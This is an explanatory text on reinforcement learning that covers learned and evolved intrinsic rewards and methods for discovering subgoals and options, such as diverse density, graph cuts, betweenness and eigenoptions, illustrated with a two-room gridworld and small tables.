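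The gap would matter in the two-room gridworld if evolution produced a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the doorway. The agent could walk to the doorway and then keep pushing against the wall above it, which leaves it in place. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while reaching G is worth at most 1, so the agent would never leave. An option that stops on arrival avoids this problem, because the agent can collect the reward only once per run of the option.

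The winning rewards in the two experiments avoid it in other ways. A box is half-open for only one step, and the agent can't open it again until it has closed. In the foraging world, the reward for an action drops to zero if the agent repeats it immediately. Each reward therefore leads the agent to do something else, but neither marks when a reusable skill would be complete. Singh and colleagues did not use evolved rewards to build options, leaving that to later work.

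### What the search costs, and what it depends on

Evaluating a reward function takes at least one lifetime of learning, and usually many, because a single life may go well by luck. In the boxes world with food throughout, which has only 36 cells, testing 54,000 reward functions for 200 lives of 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps. Singh and colleagues also repeated the estimates with different learning rates and amounts of random exploration, and kept the best result for each reward function.

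The number of possible reward functions grows quickly with the number of features. In the two-room gridworld, the reward could depend on which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. Ten such patterns occur, including one found only at the doorway, which has walls above and below it. If the reward for each pattern can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, reward functions. Adding one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the agent is carrying something, doubles the number of patterns to 20 and raises the number of reward functions to about 3.5 billion.

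Better search methods can avoid trying every candidate reward function. Barto and colleagues point to Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), who searched for reward functions using genetic programming, in which the candidates are small programs. Evolution can also work with a measure of good behaviour that is neither detailed nor smooth, such as a count of meals, an advantage that Floreano and Urzelai emphasise in *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents*. But they warn that evolution on a physical robot can be very slow, because many individuals have to take turns on the same machine over several generations.

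The result also depends heavily on which worlds are sampled. Delaying the food changed the reward for opening a box from 0.2 or 0.1 to −0.01. If worms always came back in the same corridor, a strong reward for trying something different would waste most of the agent's time. In the two-room gridworld, a reward for a cell with walls above and below would still work if the doorway moved to another row. But it would score no better in the search than a reward for cell D unless some of the sampled worlds had their doorways elsewhere.

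Neither experiment tested the winning reward in a new kind of world. The boxes world has only six layouts, so a sample of 200 almost certainly included them all. Singh and colleagues also chose which values to try based on their earlier experience with the boxes worlds. With evolution, the designer doesn't have to list salient events, but still chooses the fitness function, the worlds and the features that a reward can depend on.

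### Learning the reward by gradient

An agent's learning rule is usually a formula that one can differentiate, which offers a cheaper way to improve the reward than breeding and testing whole populations. Suppose that θ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy and η for those of its intrinsic reward. The agent takes a learning step of size α to increase J, its expected intrinsic reward:

θ′ = θ + α ∂J(θ, η)/∂θ

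The new policy θ′ depends on η, because the agent learned from the reward that η defines. If K(θ′) is the extrinsic reward that the new policy earns, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in the intrinsic reward:

∂K/∂η = (∂K/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

The outer search can then adjust η in the direction that would have made the agent's learning more useful. That direction comes from a *meta-gradient*, a gradient taken through the learning process.

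Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used this method over many simulated lifetimes. Each agent started life with a random policy and learned only from the intrinsic reward, which a neural network computed from the agent's whole history. Differentiating through an entire life would take too much computation, so they differentiated through a few updates at a time and used a learned estimate of the extrinsic reward still to come.

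In one experiment, the agent had to search a set of rooms for a hidden goal that moved only between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return to it. In another experiment, two objects swapped values partway through life, and the learned reward began to weaken the agent's existing habits shortly before the change. The learned rewards also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm, and for agents whose actions had been rearranged, a change that would have made a copied policy useless.

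These results support the division Singh and colleagues proposed, in which the reward stores what is common to many lives. They also go further, because the reward can change during a life according to what the agent has found. But like the evolved rewards, this reward has no stopping points.

*Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with a "manager" that chooses among options and primitive actions to solve a range of tasks. Each option has two neural networks, one for its reward and one for its probability of stopping, which together define its subgoal. The option's policy learns from these networks, and meta-gradients adjust the networks according to how useful the resulting option is to the manager. A penalty for switching makes the manager more likely to stay with an option for more than a step or two.

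They tested the method in gridworlds and in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments seen from a first-person view. The manager used the discovered options often, and a new manager that started from scratch learned unfamiliar tasks faster with them. This is better evidence of reuse than the robot experiment, since the tasks in the final test had played no part in shaping the options. But the method still needs training tasks with extrinsic rewards. A gradient can also only improve on what the agent has already experienced, so if no task ever leads the agent through the doorway, the gradient contains no information about the right room.

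### Evolving reward programs with language models

A language model can write a reward function as code, which gives an evolutionary search a much better starting point than random numbers. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a written description of the task, and asked for several candidate reward programs. They trained an agent on each one, measured its success, and gave the best program back to the model with a summary of how training had gone. The model then wrote altered versions for the next round.

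Across 29 environments, the evolved programs produced better agents than rewards written by human experts on 83% of tasks. The search needed far fewer candidates than the boxes experiment did, because the model could use knowledge of physics, code and the task to propose sensible changes. The search still had to train a new agent for every candidate, which is practical only with a very fast simulator.

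Eureka writes the reward for a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, but a designer still chooses the task and supplies the measure of success. *REvolve* (2025), by Hazra and colleagues, replaced the numerical measure with human judgements of the agents' behaviour, for tasks such as driving where good performance is hard to put into a formula. People still supplied the goal through their preferences.

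*Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) moved the outer search to a different part of the agent, the rule by which it updates its policy and predictions. The search used the experience of a large population of agents, and the rule it found outperformed existing hand-designed ones on Atari games. The agents' extrinsic rewards still came from their training environments.

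## How can an agent find bottlenecks by comparing its successes and failures?

Searching for a good reward function takes many lifetimes of learning, but an agent can look for subgoals within a single lifetime by using the record of its own attempts at a task. In the two-room gridworld, every path from S to G passes through the doorway, while many failed attempts never leave the left room. The doorway is a *bottleneck*, a state that paths between large regions of the environment must pass through. A state that is common on successful paths and rare on failed ones may well be a bottleneck.

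McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, applies it to a two-room gridworld and a simulated robot. The simpler approach they considered, creating many options at random and letting the agent try them out, has two drawbacks. Poor options can make exploration worse, and every added option gives the agent more to choose from.

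### Counting visits

In an earlier paper, *Learning Hierarchical Control Structure for Multiple Tasks and Changing Environments*, Digney (1998) wanted a simulated robot to reuse pieces of behaviour across a series of related tasks. According to McGovern and Barto, Digney's system chose as subgoals the states that the agent visited often or where the reward rose steeply.

Counting visits alone can identify the wrong cells as bottlenecks. Before a random agent first enters the right room of the two-room gridworld, it spends about 11 steps in the average left-room cell but only about 4 in the doorway.

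Counting each state at most once per path works better. The doorway then gets one count from every successful path, while most other cells get fewer as the agent learns to take more direct paths. McGovern and Barto compared the two ways of counting in a gridworld of 21 by 10 cells, the same size as the running example. They combined paths from 30 runs, taken from the middle of learning, around the 30th to 40th attempts. The doorway was much easier to see when each state was counted at most once per path.

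Those counts were still noisy, however. They are also hard to use in a continuous or very large state space, where an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, and they provide no principled way to learn from failed attempts.

### Diverse density

McGovern and Barto found a better score, *diverse density*, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, where Maron and Lozano-Perez wanted to predict which drug molecules would bind to a protein. A molecule can bend into many shapes. If it binds, at least one of its shapes must fit the protein, but the experiment does not reveal which. If it does not bind, none of its shapes fit. Each molecule is therefore a "bag" of shapes with a single label, positive if the molecule binds and negative if it does not. The right shape should be close to at least one shape in every positive bag and far from every shape in the negative bags. Diverse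 density measures how well a candidate meets this description.

For subgoals, each path is a bag and the states on it are its contents. Successful paths are positive bags and failed paths are negative ones. The calculation starts with the probability that a visited state x matches a candidate subgoal s, which falls as the distance between them grows:

p(x, s) = exp(−‖x − s‖²)

If distance is measured in cells, the match is 1 for the same cell, 0.37 for a neighbouring cell and 0.02 for a cell two columns away. The next step combines the matches along a path B:

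- for a successful path, q⁺(s, B) = 1 − ∏ [1 − p(x, s)], the probability that at least one state on the path matches s;
- for a failed path, q⁻(s, B) = ∏ [1 − p(x, s)], the probability that no state on the path matches s.

Both products run over all the states x in B. The diverse density of s multiplies the results for all the paths:

DD(s) = ∏ q⁺(s, B) over successful paths × ∏ q⁻(s, B) over failed paths

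The state with the highest score is the most probable target if all states were equally likely targets at the start and the paths are independent of one another once the target is fixed.

Suppose, for example, that only one state on each path is close enough to a candidate to matter. A successful path then multiplies the candidate's score by p, the probability that the path matches the candidate, and a failed path multiplies it by 1 − p. All three of the agent's successful paths match the doorway with probability 0.9. Two of them match an ordinary room cell with probability 0.9, and the third matches it with probability 0.1. The agent then fails on a path that goes through the doorway and stays away from the room cell.

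| Path | Factor for doorway | Factor for room cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| First success | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second success | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third success | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Score after three successes** | **0.729** | **0.081** |
| One failure | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Score after the failure** | **0.0729** | **0.0729** |

After three successes, the doorway's score is nine times that of the room cell, but a single failure removes the whole advantage. With the formula for p, the loss is permanent, because an agent that stands in the doorway matches it with probability 1. One failed path through the doorway then multiplies its score by 0, and later successes cannot raise it. Maron and Lozano-Perez had pointed out that "one well placed negative instance" is enough to bring a score down.

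### From a score to an option

The whole method runs while the agent is learning its task:

1. After each attempt, the agent stores the path and labels it as a success or a failure. It leaves states near the start and the end out of the bag.
2. It calculates the diverse density of every state and finds the peaks.
3. For each peak state c, it updates a running average, c̄ ← λ(c̄ + 1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
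4. If the average passes a threshold and the state passes a hand-set filter, the agent creates an option with that state as its subgoal. The option can start in any state that the agent visited within n steps before reaching the subgoal on a stored path. It stops at the subgoal, or if the agent leaves this set of starting states.
5. The agent learns the option's policy by *experience replay*, which means running the learning update again on stored moves. The reward is −1 per step and 0 when the option stops, so shorter routes are better.

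The agent keeps a running average because early scores are based on only a few paths and are unreliable. With λ = 0.9, the average is 0.9 after a state's first peak and 1.71 after its second, and it levels off at 9. A state that peaks early and keeps peaking will therefore pass the threshold first.

The reward in step 5 has a loophole because the agent can also stop the option, and so avoid further penalties of −1 per step, by leaving the set of starting states. McGovern and Barto note that the agent can receive an additional penalty for leaving.

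### Faster learning in two rooms

In McGovern and Barto's main experiment, the agent started each attempt in a random cell of the left room and had to reach the bottom right corner of the other room. One move in ten went in a random direction. The agent could create one option per run, and did so after about 20 attempts. Over 30 runs, most of the subgoals it chose were near the doorway. After creating the option, it reached the goal in far fewer steps than an agent with only primitive actions, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

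This experiment did not compare successes with failures. The researchers counted every path that reached the goal as a success, however long it took, and created no negative bags, so they tested only the half of the formula that handles successful paths. That half can't fully single out a doorway. In the running example, every successful path includes the doorway and the cell on each side of it, so all three get a perfect score.

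McGovern and Barto then checked whether the option itself was responsible for the faster learning. The agent had done extra computation when it replayed its stored moves to train the option, and that might have helped on its own. They ran two further agents that replayed moves but created no options:

- One replayed moves from anywhere on its paths, with about the same number of updates as the agent with the option. It learned faster than an agent without replay, but more slowly than the agent with the option.
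- The other replayed only the moves that would have trained the option, and used them to update its ordinary Q-values. It did almost as well as the agent with the option.

Within a single task, then, most of the benefit came from learning early how to reach the doorway. It made little difference whether the agent stored that knowledge as an option or in its ordinary values.

The difference appeared when the researchers moved the goal to the top right corner and made the moves less reliable, so that two in ten went in a random direction. An agent that kept its option from the first task learned the new task much faster than an agent with only primitive actions. Two other agents kept Q-values from the first task instead, one for all states and the other only for states where the option could start. Both did far worse than the agent with the option, which, unlike their Q-values, was not tied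 to the old goal.

These results are good evidence that an option can preserve knowledge that ordinary values lose. But the transfer test used the same two rooms, and the new goal was again on the far side of the doorway, so the test doesn't show whether options help more generally. That depends on how well they fit the later tasks.

### A robot and a ball

The same method found a subgoal for a simulated robot with continuous sensor readings. The robot had seven distance sensors, a gripper and a simple camera with a 140-degree view. It had to find a ball, pick it up and put it down close to a wall without touching any wall.

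Over 30 runs, the robot usually chose a subgoal of being close to the ball and facing it. A robot has to do this before it can grip the ball, so the option should be useful in any task that involves moving the ball. However, the researchers had already narrowed the search to two measurements, the width of the ball in the camera image and its distance from the centre, so the agent only had to find the right values for them. The experiment also did not measure whether the option sped up learning.

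### What the method needs before it can start

An agent has to reach the goal several times before it has successes to analyse, so the method can't shorten the long random search for the first success. McGovern and Barto noted that this limits the problems their approach can handle.

The method also needs the hand-set filter. If the agent always starts at S and ends at G, both cells are on every successful path and get the highest possible score. Neighbouring cells also score well. A designer has to decide how large an area around the start and the goal to exclude, and the method would miss any doorway inside it.

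The method also assumes that successful paths share a bottleneck. *Automatically Learning Useful Subgoals/Options*, a set of university lecture slides, raises the case where several routes lead to the goal. Suppose the wall in the worked example had a second doorway, and two of the three successful paths used D while the third used the other doorway. D would then score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, no better than the ordinary room cell.

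To get around this, Maron and Lozano-Perez suggest searching for a pair of targets and counting a path as a match if it comes close to either. The two doorways together would then score 0.729. But the agent would have to test about 20,000 pairs of cells instead of about 200 single cells, and someone would have to decide in advance to look for pairs.

### When failures pass through the doorway

An agent can go through the doorway and still fail, for example by running out of time in the right room. Kretchmar, Feil and Bansal, in *Improved Automatic Discovery of Subgoals for Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2003), found that this was usually why the method failed when they tried it on a larger two-room problem. More experience makes this problem worse. If one failed attempt in ten goes through the doorway, the probability that none of the first 20 failures does is 0.9²⁰, or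 about 12%.

They also complained that the method worked only after they had carefully adjusted the number of paths, their maximum length and the point at which recording began. Without the filter, states around the goal scored highest, followed by those near the start, then the doorway. The formula also relies on physical distance, which can be misleading. In the two-room gridworld, the bottom cells on either side of the wall are two columns apart, but the walk between them takes 12 steps.

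Their replacement, the FD algorithm, ignores failed paths. Its name stands for frequency and distance, which it multiplies to score each state:

score(s) = f(s) · d(s)

The frequency f(s) is the share of successful paths that contain s, after the removal of any loops. The distance d(s) is high for states near the middle of a path and low near its ends, so it takes over the job of the filter. To calculate it, the algorithm first finds

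m(s) = 2 · min(steps from start, steps to goal) / path length

and takes the smallest value over all the successful paths that contain s. A bell-shaped curve then converts m(s) into d(s). On a shortest path from S to G in the running example, the doorway is 14 steps from the start of a 29-step path, so its m is 0.97. A cell next to G has an m of only 0.07.

Kretchmar and colleagues tested the algorithm on two rooms joined by a two-cell doorway, and it gave its highest score to one of the doorway cells. They discarded roughly the first 150 paths, because early paths are long and inefficient, and used the next 50. By then the agent had already learned a good deal about its task, so the option would mainly be useful for later tasks. They reported the scores but did not test whether the option improved learning.

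The FD algorithm also has its own weakness, because it takes the smallest m over all the paths. One successful path that starts beside the doorway reduces the doorway's m from 0.97 to 0.125. The algorithm also prefers the middle of a path, which makes sense only if the bottleneck is there.

McGovern and Barto suggested keeping the failures but giving them less weight, or grading each path by how successful it was. *RMSWeb* (2026) instead trains agents to carry out tasks on websites by comparing a successful and a failed run of the same task, working backwards from the end. It looks for the last point at which the agent was in a similar situation in both runs but took different actions, and where a language model's diagnosis of the failure fits what happened. It then keeps the action from the successful run as a training example. The researchers collected about 4,500 such examples.

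A state that occurs in both a success and a failure loses most of its score in diverse density, but RMSWeb starts its comparison at such a state because the two runs can show which action made the difference. This gives the agent a decision to practise rather than an option that ends at a subgoal.

### Subgoals shared by many tasks

An agent with several tasks can find bottlenecks without success and failure labels. *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery* (Bacon, 2013) describes a 2002 algorithm by Stolle and Precup that chooses as subgoals the states an agent visits often while solving different tasks in the same environment. An option can start in the states that appear more often than average on paths to its subgoal.

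In the two-room gridworld, suppose the agent gets many pairs of random start and goal cells and solves each with a shortest path. Half of the pairs have the start and goal in different rooms, so the doorway is on about 50% of the paths, compared with about 6% for the average room cell. The cells on either side of the doorway are on slightly more paths than the doorway, because some paths that stay within one room also cross them. An option that stops in one of these cells would be almost as useful as one that stops in the doorway.

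Varying the start and goal also reduces the need for a filter, since no single pair of endpoints appears on every path. In a gridworld with bottlenecks, Stolle and Precup's algorithm identified them. In an empty grid, which has no bottlenecks, it still produced options that helped the agent explore faster. Frequently visited states can therefore be good subgoals even if they don't separate two regions.

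The agent still has to solve a range of tasks before it can count the states that their solutions share. Bacon also criticises visit-frequency methods for relying heavily on rules of thumb, which makes them hard to compare. He argues that dividing the network of states into clusters is an easier way to find bottlenecks, and it needs no successful path.

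## Can bottlenecks be found without any task?

An agent can look for bottlenecks before it has solved any task, using only a *state graph*, a network whose nodes are states and whose links are the transitions the agent can make. The graph of the two-room gridworld has 201 nodes, one for each cell, and 362 links: 180 inside each room and one on either side of the doorway. It contains no start, goal or reward, so what the agent learns from it applies to any task in the same rooms.

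### Cutting the graph in two

A *cut* divides the states into two groups, with some links crossing between them. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats the links as pipes, each with a capacity. The agent picks a source state and a target state, and a standard algorithm finds the cut between them whose crossing links have the smallest total capacity. If all links have equal capacity, removing one link beside the doorway separates S from G.

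The smallest cut can be useless, however. If the doorway were three cells wide, separating the rooms would mean removing three links. Removing two would cut off S on its own, because S is in a corner. Menache and colleagues therefore accept a cut only if it scores well on

quality = (states in one group × states in the other) / links cut

Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, used a different score, the *normalised cut*:

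NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(B, A)/vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the number of recorded moves from group A to group B, and vol(A) is the number of recorded moves that start in A. The first term estimates the probability that an agent in A crosses to B on its next move, and the second estimates the probability that an agent in B crosses to A, so a good cut has a low score.

If the agent has made each possible move in the two-room gridworld once in each direction, the two scores are:

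| Cut | Links cut | Quality | Normalised cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between the doorway and the right room | 1 | 10,100 | 0.0055 |
| Down the middle of the left room | 10 | 755 | 0.074 |
| Around one corner cell | 2 | 100 | 1.0 |

For the doorway, 363 moves start on one side of the cut and 361 on the other, so the normalised cut is 1/363 + 1/361. The doorway does much better on both scores.

Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut under the same conditions as McGovern and Barto's two-room experiment. The agent was learning noticeably faster than ordinary Q-learning within two or three attempts, while diverse density took about 25 attempts to do so. The test still relied partly on a task, because the agent used the goal as the target of its cuts.

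An extended version, Segmented Q-Cut, divides the graph at each bottleneck it finds and then searches the pieces separately. In a maze of six rooms, it found its first bottleneck halfway through the first attempt on average, before the agent had reached the goal. It had found three by the middle of the second attempt.

### Cutting a map of recent moves

Q-Cut works on the graph of everything the agent has experienced, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of states visited. Twice as many states can therefore take eight times as long. The method of Şimşek and colleagues, called L-Cut, avoids this by using only a short stretch of recent experience:

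1. After every 500 moves, the agent builds a graph of those moves alone. Each link has a weight equal to the number of times the agent used it.
2. It searches for the division with the lowest normalised cut.
3. If the score is below 0.05, the states at the ends of the crossing links count as "hits".
4. A state becomes a subgoal if it has appeared in more than 10 of these graphs and was a hit in more than a quarter of them.
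5. The agent creates an option to reach the subgoal. The option can start in states on the other side of the cut, up to about ten steps away.

The fourth step is necessary because a short random walk often produces a narrow place by accident. An agent that wanders from one corner of an empty room to another may leave a trail that is narrow in the middle, although the room has no bottleneck. The location of these accidental narrow places varies from walk to walk, while a real doorway shows up repeatedly in the same place.

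Over 50 runs in a two-room gridworld, L-Cut identified exactly one subgoal per run. It was the doorway in 34 runs and a cell next to the doorway in the other 16. The agent reached its goal much sooner than an agent without options, and randomly chosen subgoals did not help. The agent also needed a tiny penalty for each move. Without it, nothing early in learning favored a single move over an option lasting many steps.

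A bottleneck can be an event, such as picking up a passenger, as well as a place. In the taxi task, a common test problem, a taxi on a grid of 5 by 5 cells must pick up a passenger at one of four stops and drop them off at another. A state combines the taxi's cell, the passenger's location and the destination, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. For a given destination, the graph has five copies of the grid, one for each place the passenger can be, including inside the taxi. The only way to get from a copy where the passenger is waiting to the copy where they are on board is to pick them up at their stop, so the pickup connects the two copies like a doorway between two rooms of 25 cells.

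L-Cut found an average of 12.23 subgoals per run in this task. Of these, 93.2% were arriving at the passenger's location or picking up the passenger, and 4.3% were at the two main bottlenecks in the street grid. L-Cut learned faster than ordinary Q-learning early on.

The number of subgoals depends heavily on the thresholds. In an earlier report with the same title, Şimşek and colleagues required a state to be a hit in only 10% of its graphs instead of 25%. That version found 30 subgoals per run, about a third of which were not bottlenecks but lay within two steps of one. Stricter selection did not speed up learning in either report, and performance declined gradually as the threshold rose. Every setting did at least as well as Q-learning.

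Cutting recent graphs can also reveal bottlenecks that a cut through the whole graph misses. Suppose a lift provides a shortcut between two distant cells of a large open grid. Any balanced cut through the whole grid crosses many ordinary links. In an example from the 2005 paper, the best cut singled out 20 ordinary states along with the two ends of the shortcut. If the agent has recently wandered around one end, taken the shortcut and wandered around the other end, its recent graph has two clumps joined by a single link.

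### Measuring novelty instead of building a graph

An agent can detect a doorway with even less computation, because going through one tends to take it from cells it has visited often to cells it has not visited recently. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, defined the novelty of a group of states as 1/√n, where n is the average number of visits to them since the count was last reset. A state's *relative novelty* is the novelty of the state and those that follow it, divided by the novelty of the states just before it. Şimşek and Barto looked seven moves in each direction.

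Suppose the agent has visited each of the last few cells in the left room nine times and now enters the doorway and the right room for the first time. The novelty is 1/3 before the doorway and 1 from the doorway on, so the doorway scores 3. In the middle of a room, the agent has usually visited the cells before and after its current one about equally often, so the score is close to 1.

One high score proves little. In 1,000 random walks of 1,000 steps each, the doorway scored above 2 on 7.1% of occasions, compared with 0.56% for other cells. Şimşek and Barto used these rates to calculate how much evidence the agent should require. They assumed that only about one state in a hundred was a bottleneck, and that choosing a wrong subgoal cost a hundred times as much as missing a right one. Under those assumptions, a state becomes a subgoal when

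number of high scores > 0.026 × (number of scores) + 3.53

A state with 100 scores needs seven high ones. The doorway gets about seven on average, while another cell gets fewer than one.

The doorway became a subgoal in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of all subgoals were within two steps of it. This is close to the method's best possible result, because the researchers had measured the two rates in the same two rooms. The method was much less precise in the six-room maze, where it found an average of 15.3 subgoals per run. Of these, 30% were doorways and another 24% were next to one. The options still sped up learning greatly.

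The agent needs the same small amount of computation at every step, however many states there are. In a direct comparison, L-Cut learned slightly faster than relative novelty in later attempts, even though relative novelty used the best known settings for that gridworld.

### Counting shortest paths

A doorway also lies between many pairs of places that an agent might want to travel between. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that this makes it a useful subgoal even if the graph has no clear division. They measured it with *betweenness*:

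b(v) = Σ w(s, t) · σ(s, t, v)/σ(s, t)

The sum runs over pairs of states s and t other than v. Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. The weight w(s, t) can make some pairs count more than others.

With equal weights, the score of the doorway D depends only on counting pairs of cells. The other 200 cells form 19,900 pairs, and D is on every path between the 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs in different rooms. The cells on either side of the doorway score slightly higher, as they do with Stolle and Precup's method. This makes them the local peaks of betweenness, which Şimşek and Barto use as subgoals.

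They also applied the measure to a version of the playroom. Betweenness was highest where the agent could change the light, the music or the monkey's state. The graph led to much the same subgoals as a designer's list of salient events, though no one had marked light or sound as interesting. But a designer had still chosen to include in each state's description whether the light and the music were on.

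In tic-tac-toe, the weights counted only paths that ended in a win. Ten of the peaks were positions from which the agent could set up a fork, which creates two threats to win, only one of which the opponent can block.

Şimşek and Barto tested the options on 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals in each of three worlds: two rooms, an open grid with a shortcut, and the playroom. Agents with these options needed far fewer steps than agents with primitive actions alone. Random subgoals sometimes helped too, but much less.

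Betweenness can also account for movement penalties. One test grid had low-penalty and high-penalty squares, arranged so that a few low-penalty squares served as passages between two sides. No wall separated the sides, so methods based on how states are connected had no bottleneck to detect. L-Cut and relative novelty identified fewer than 0.05 subgoals per run, while betweenness identified the passages.

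Its disadvantage is that the agent needs the whole graph. As a partial remedy, Şimşek and Barto had an agent look for peaks in graphs of its last 1,000 moves and keep the states that were peaks often enough, much as in L-Cut. They presented this as a proof of concept and did not measure whether it sped up learning.

### The smoothest pattern on a graph

Finding the lowest normalised cut exactly is impractical on a large graph, so L-Cut approximates it. The algorithm gives every state a number, chosen so that linked states have similar numbers, and divides the graph where the numbers change most sharply. An agent can also use the same numbers to find a very different kind of subgoal.

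Let f(s) be the number for state s. The roughness of f is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two ends:

roughness(f) = Σ (f(s) − f(s′))²

Giving every state the same number makes the roughness zero, but the numbers then carry no information. To rule this out, we require f to average zero over all states and its squared values to add up to 1. The smoothest f that meets both conditions gives similar numbers to states that are well connected to each other and different numbers to states that are hard to travel between.

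The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix that makes such patterns easy to calculate. It is L = D − A, where A contains a 1 for each pair of linked states and a 0 for every other pair, and D contains each state's number of links on its diagonal. Multiplying L by f adds up the differences between each state and its neighbours. An *eigenvector* of L is a pattern that this multiplication only rescales:

Lf = λf

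The scaling factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the roughness of the pattern. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of zero. The next eigenvector, the Fiedler vector, is the smoothest pattern that varies. Each later eigenvector is the smoothest pattern uncorrelated with those before it. Researchers often use a normalised version of L that adjusts for the number of links at each state.

In the two-room gridworld, the Fiedler vector is negative throughout the left room, zero at the doorway and positive throughout the right room. If we scale it so that the right room averages 100, the cell just to the right of the doorway is about 57 and the bottom right corner about 111. The first step out of the doorway therefore changes the value more than all the remaining steps to the corner. The left room mirrors these values with the opposite sign. Later eigenvectors also vary inside the rooms, for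 example from top to bottom.

### Why go to the far ends?

L-Cut looks for the place where this pattern changes sharply. Machado and colleagues instead built options that climb to its highest point. For an eigenvector e, the agent receives the intrinsic reward

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

for moving from s to s′. They call the resulting option an *eigenoption*. It stops where no further action can earn a positive total. Reversing the sign of e gives a second option that leads to the opposite end.

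With the Fiedler vector of the two-room gridworld, an agent that starts at S earns reward for approaching the doorway, passing through it and continuing to the bottom right corner. The agent never stops at D. The goal G is in that corner in this example, but the agent would go there wherever the goal was. The agent also gets feedback on almost every step, so the option is easier to learn than one that gives reward only on arrival.

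In their four-room grid, the first eigenoption to stop at a doorway was the fifth. The earlier ones led from room to room.

Far ends can be better destinations for exploration because an agent that keeps returning to a doorway seldom gets far from it. Suppose an agent in the two-room gridworld chooses at random among its four moves and an option "go to the doorway", which it can start anywhere. To get from the doorway to G, which is 15 steps away, it must make at least 15 moves in a row without choosing the option. The chance of making 15 such moves is only 3.5% (0.8¹⁵), and they must also go in the right direction. This is why doorway options alone slowed exploration in Machado and colleagues' four-room grid.

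Giving the agent only a few eigenoptions caused the same problem, since one long option can undo dozens of single moves. Exploration improved greatly once the agent had enough of them, because later eigenvectors produce options of different lengths that end in different places. The right number varied by environment.

This result is measured by *diffusion time*, the expected effort of travelling between two random states. Klissarov and colleagues describe it as a count of decisions, so an option that lasts 20 steps counts once, and the saving in actual moves may be smaller.

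### Joining the two most distant states

Jinnai and colleagues, in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, used the Fiedler vector to reduce the time that a random agent needs to visit every state. Their *covering options* work as follows:

1. Calculate the Fiedler vector of the state graph.
2. Create one option from the state with the lowest value to the state with the highest, and another for the return journey.
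3. Add the new connection to the graph and repeat.

In the two-room gridworld, the first pair joins the bottom left and bottom right corners, which are 30 steps apart. Each option can start in only one cell, so it helps only when the agent is already in that corner. But this also lets the agent use single moves everywhere else without a long option constantly moving it elsewhere.

Each new link connects the two most distant parts of the graph. This tends to raise the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, which measures how tightly connected the graph is. The expected cover time of a random walk on n states is at most roughly n² ln n / λ₂, so a higher λ₂ lowers this upper bound. But the bound is very loose. It exceeds 100 million steps for the two-room gridworld, where a random agent takes about 1,100 steps to get from one room to the other. Extra links can even increase the true cover time.

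Measured cover times are therefore better evidence:

| Four-room grid | λ₂ | Expected cover time |
|---|---:|---:|
| No options | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eight eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Eight covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Most of the improvement in this comparison comes from connecting distant states, and the choice between the two methods makes little difference. Jinnai and colleagues had to restrict each eigenoption to a single starting state, so the comparison does not test eigenoptions as Machado and colleagues designed them.

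### When the agent has seen only part of the graph

Jinnai and colleagues calculated those options from the complete graph, which a new agent does not have. An agent that has never been through the doorway has a graph of only the left room, and it cannot find the right room from that graph by computing cuts or counting shortest paths. These methods therefore cannot shorten the first random search for the right room, although they can help the agent return.

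Spectral methods, which use a graph's eigenvectors, can make better use of a partial graph. Their options lead to the far ends of the known area, which are often good places to look for new states. The agent can then recalculate the eigenvectors with any new states included. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes this as a cycle of learning a representation, deriving options from it and using them to gather more experience.

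The *successor representation* in the title is a table that lists, for each starting state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. The agent can update the table after each move, much as it updates Q-values. Machado and colleagues later showed that the table's eigenvectors are equivalent to those of the graph Laplacian, so the agent can find the same options without first building the graph.

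Another difficulty is that covering options assume the agent can reverse every transition, which is false if it can drop from a ledge but not climb back up. Klissarov and colleagues report that Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) improved exploration and handled such environments better by adding visit counts to the Laplacian. Their results were for environments small enough to list every state.

### Noisy moves and the free-energy method

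Noise can hide a bottleneck if the agent gives every link in its graph the same weight, however rarely it was used. Suppose the agent in the two-room gridworld has slipped through the wall once in each of the nine rows without a doorway. The graph then has ten links between the rooms instead of one, and the normalised cut rises from 0.0055 to 0.054. This is above L-Cut's threshold, so L-Cut no longer detects the doorway. Weighting each link by how often the agent used it would largely prevent this, because the slips are rare.

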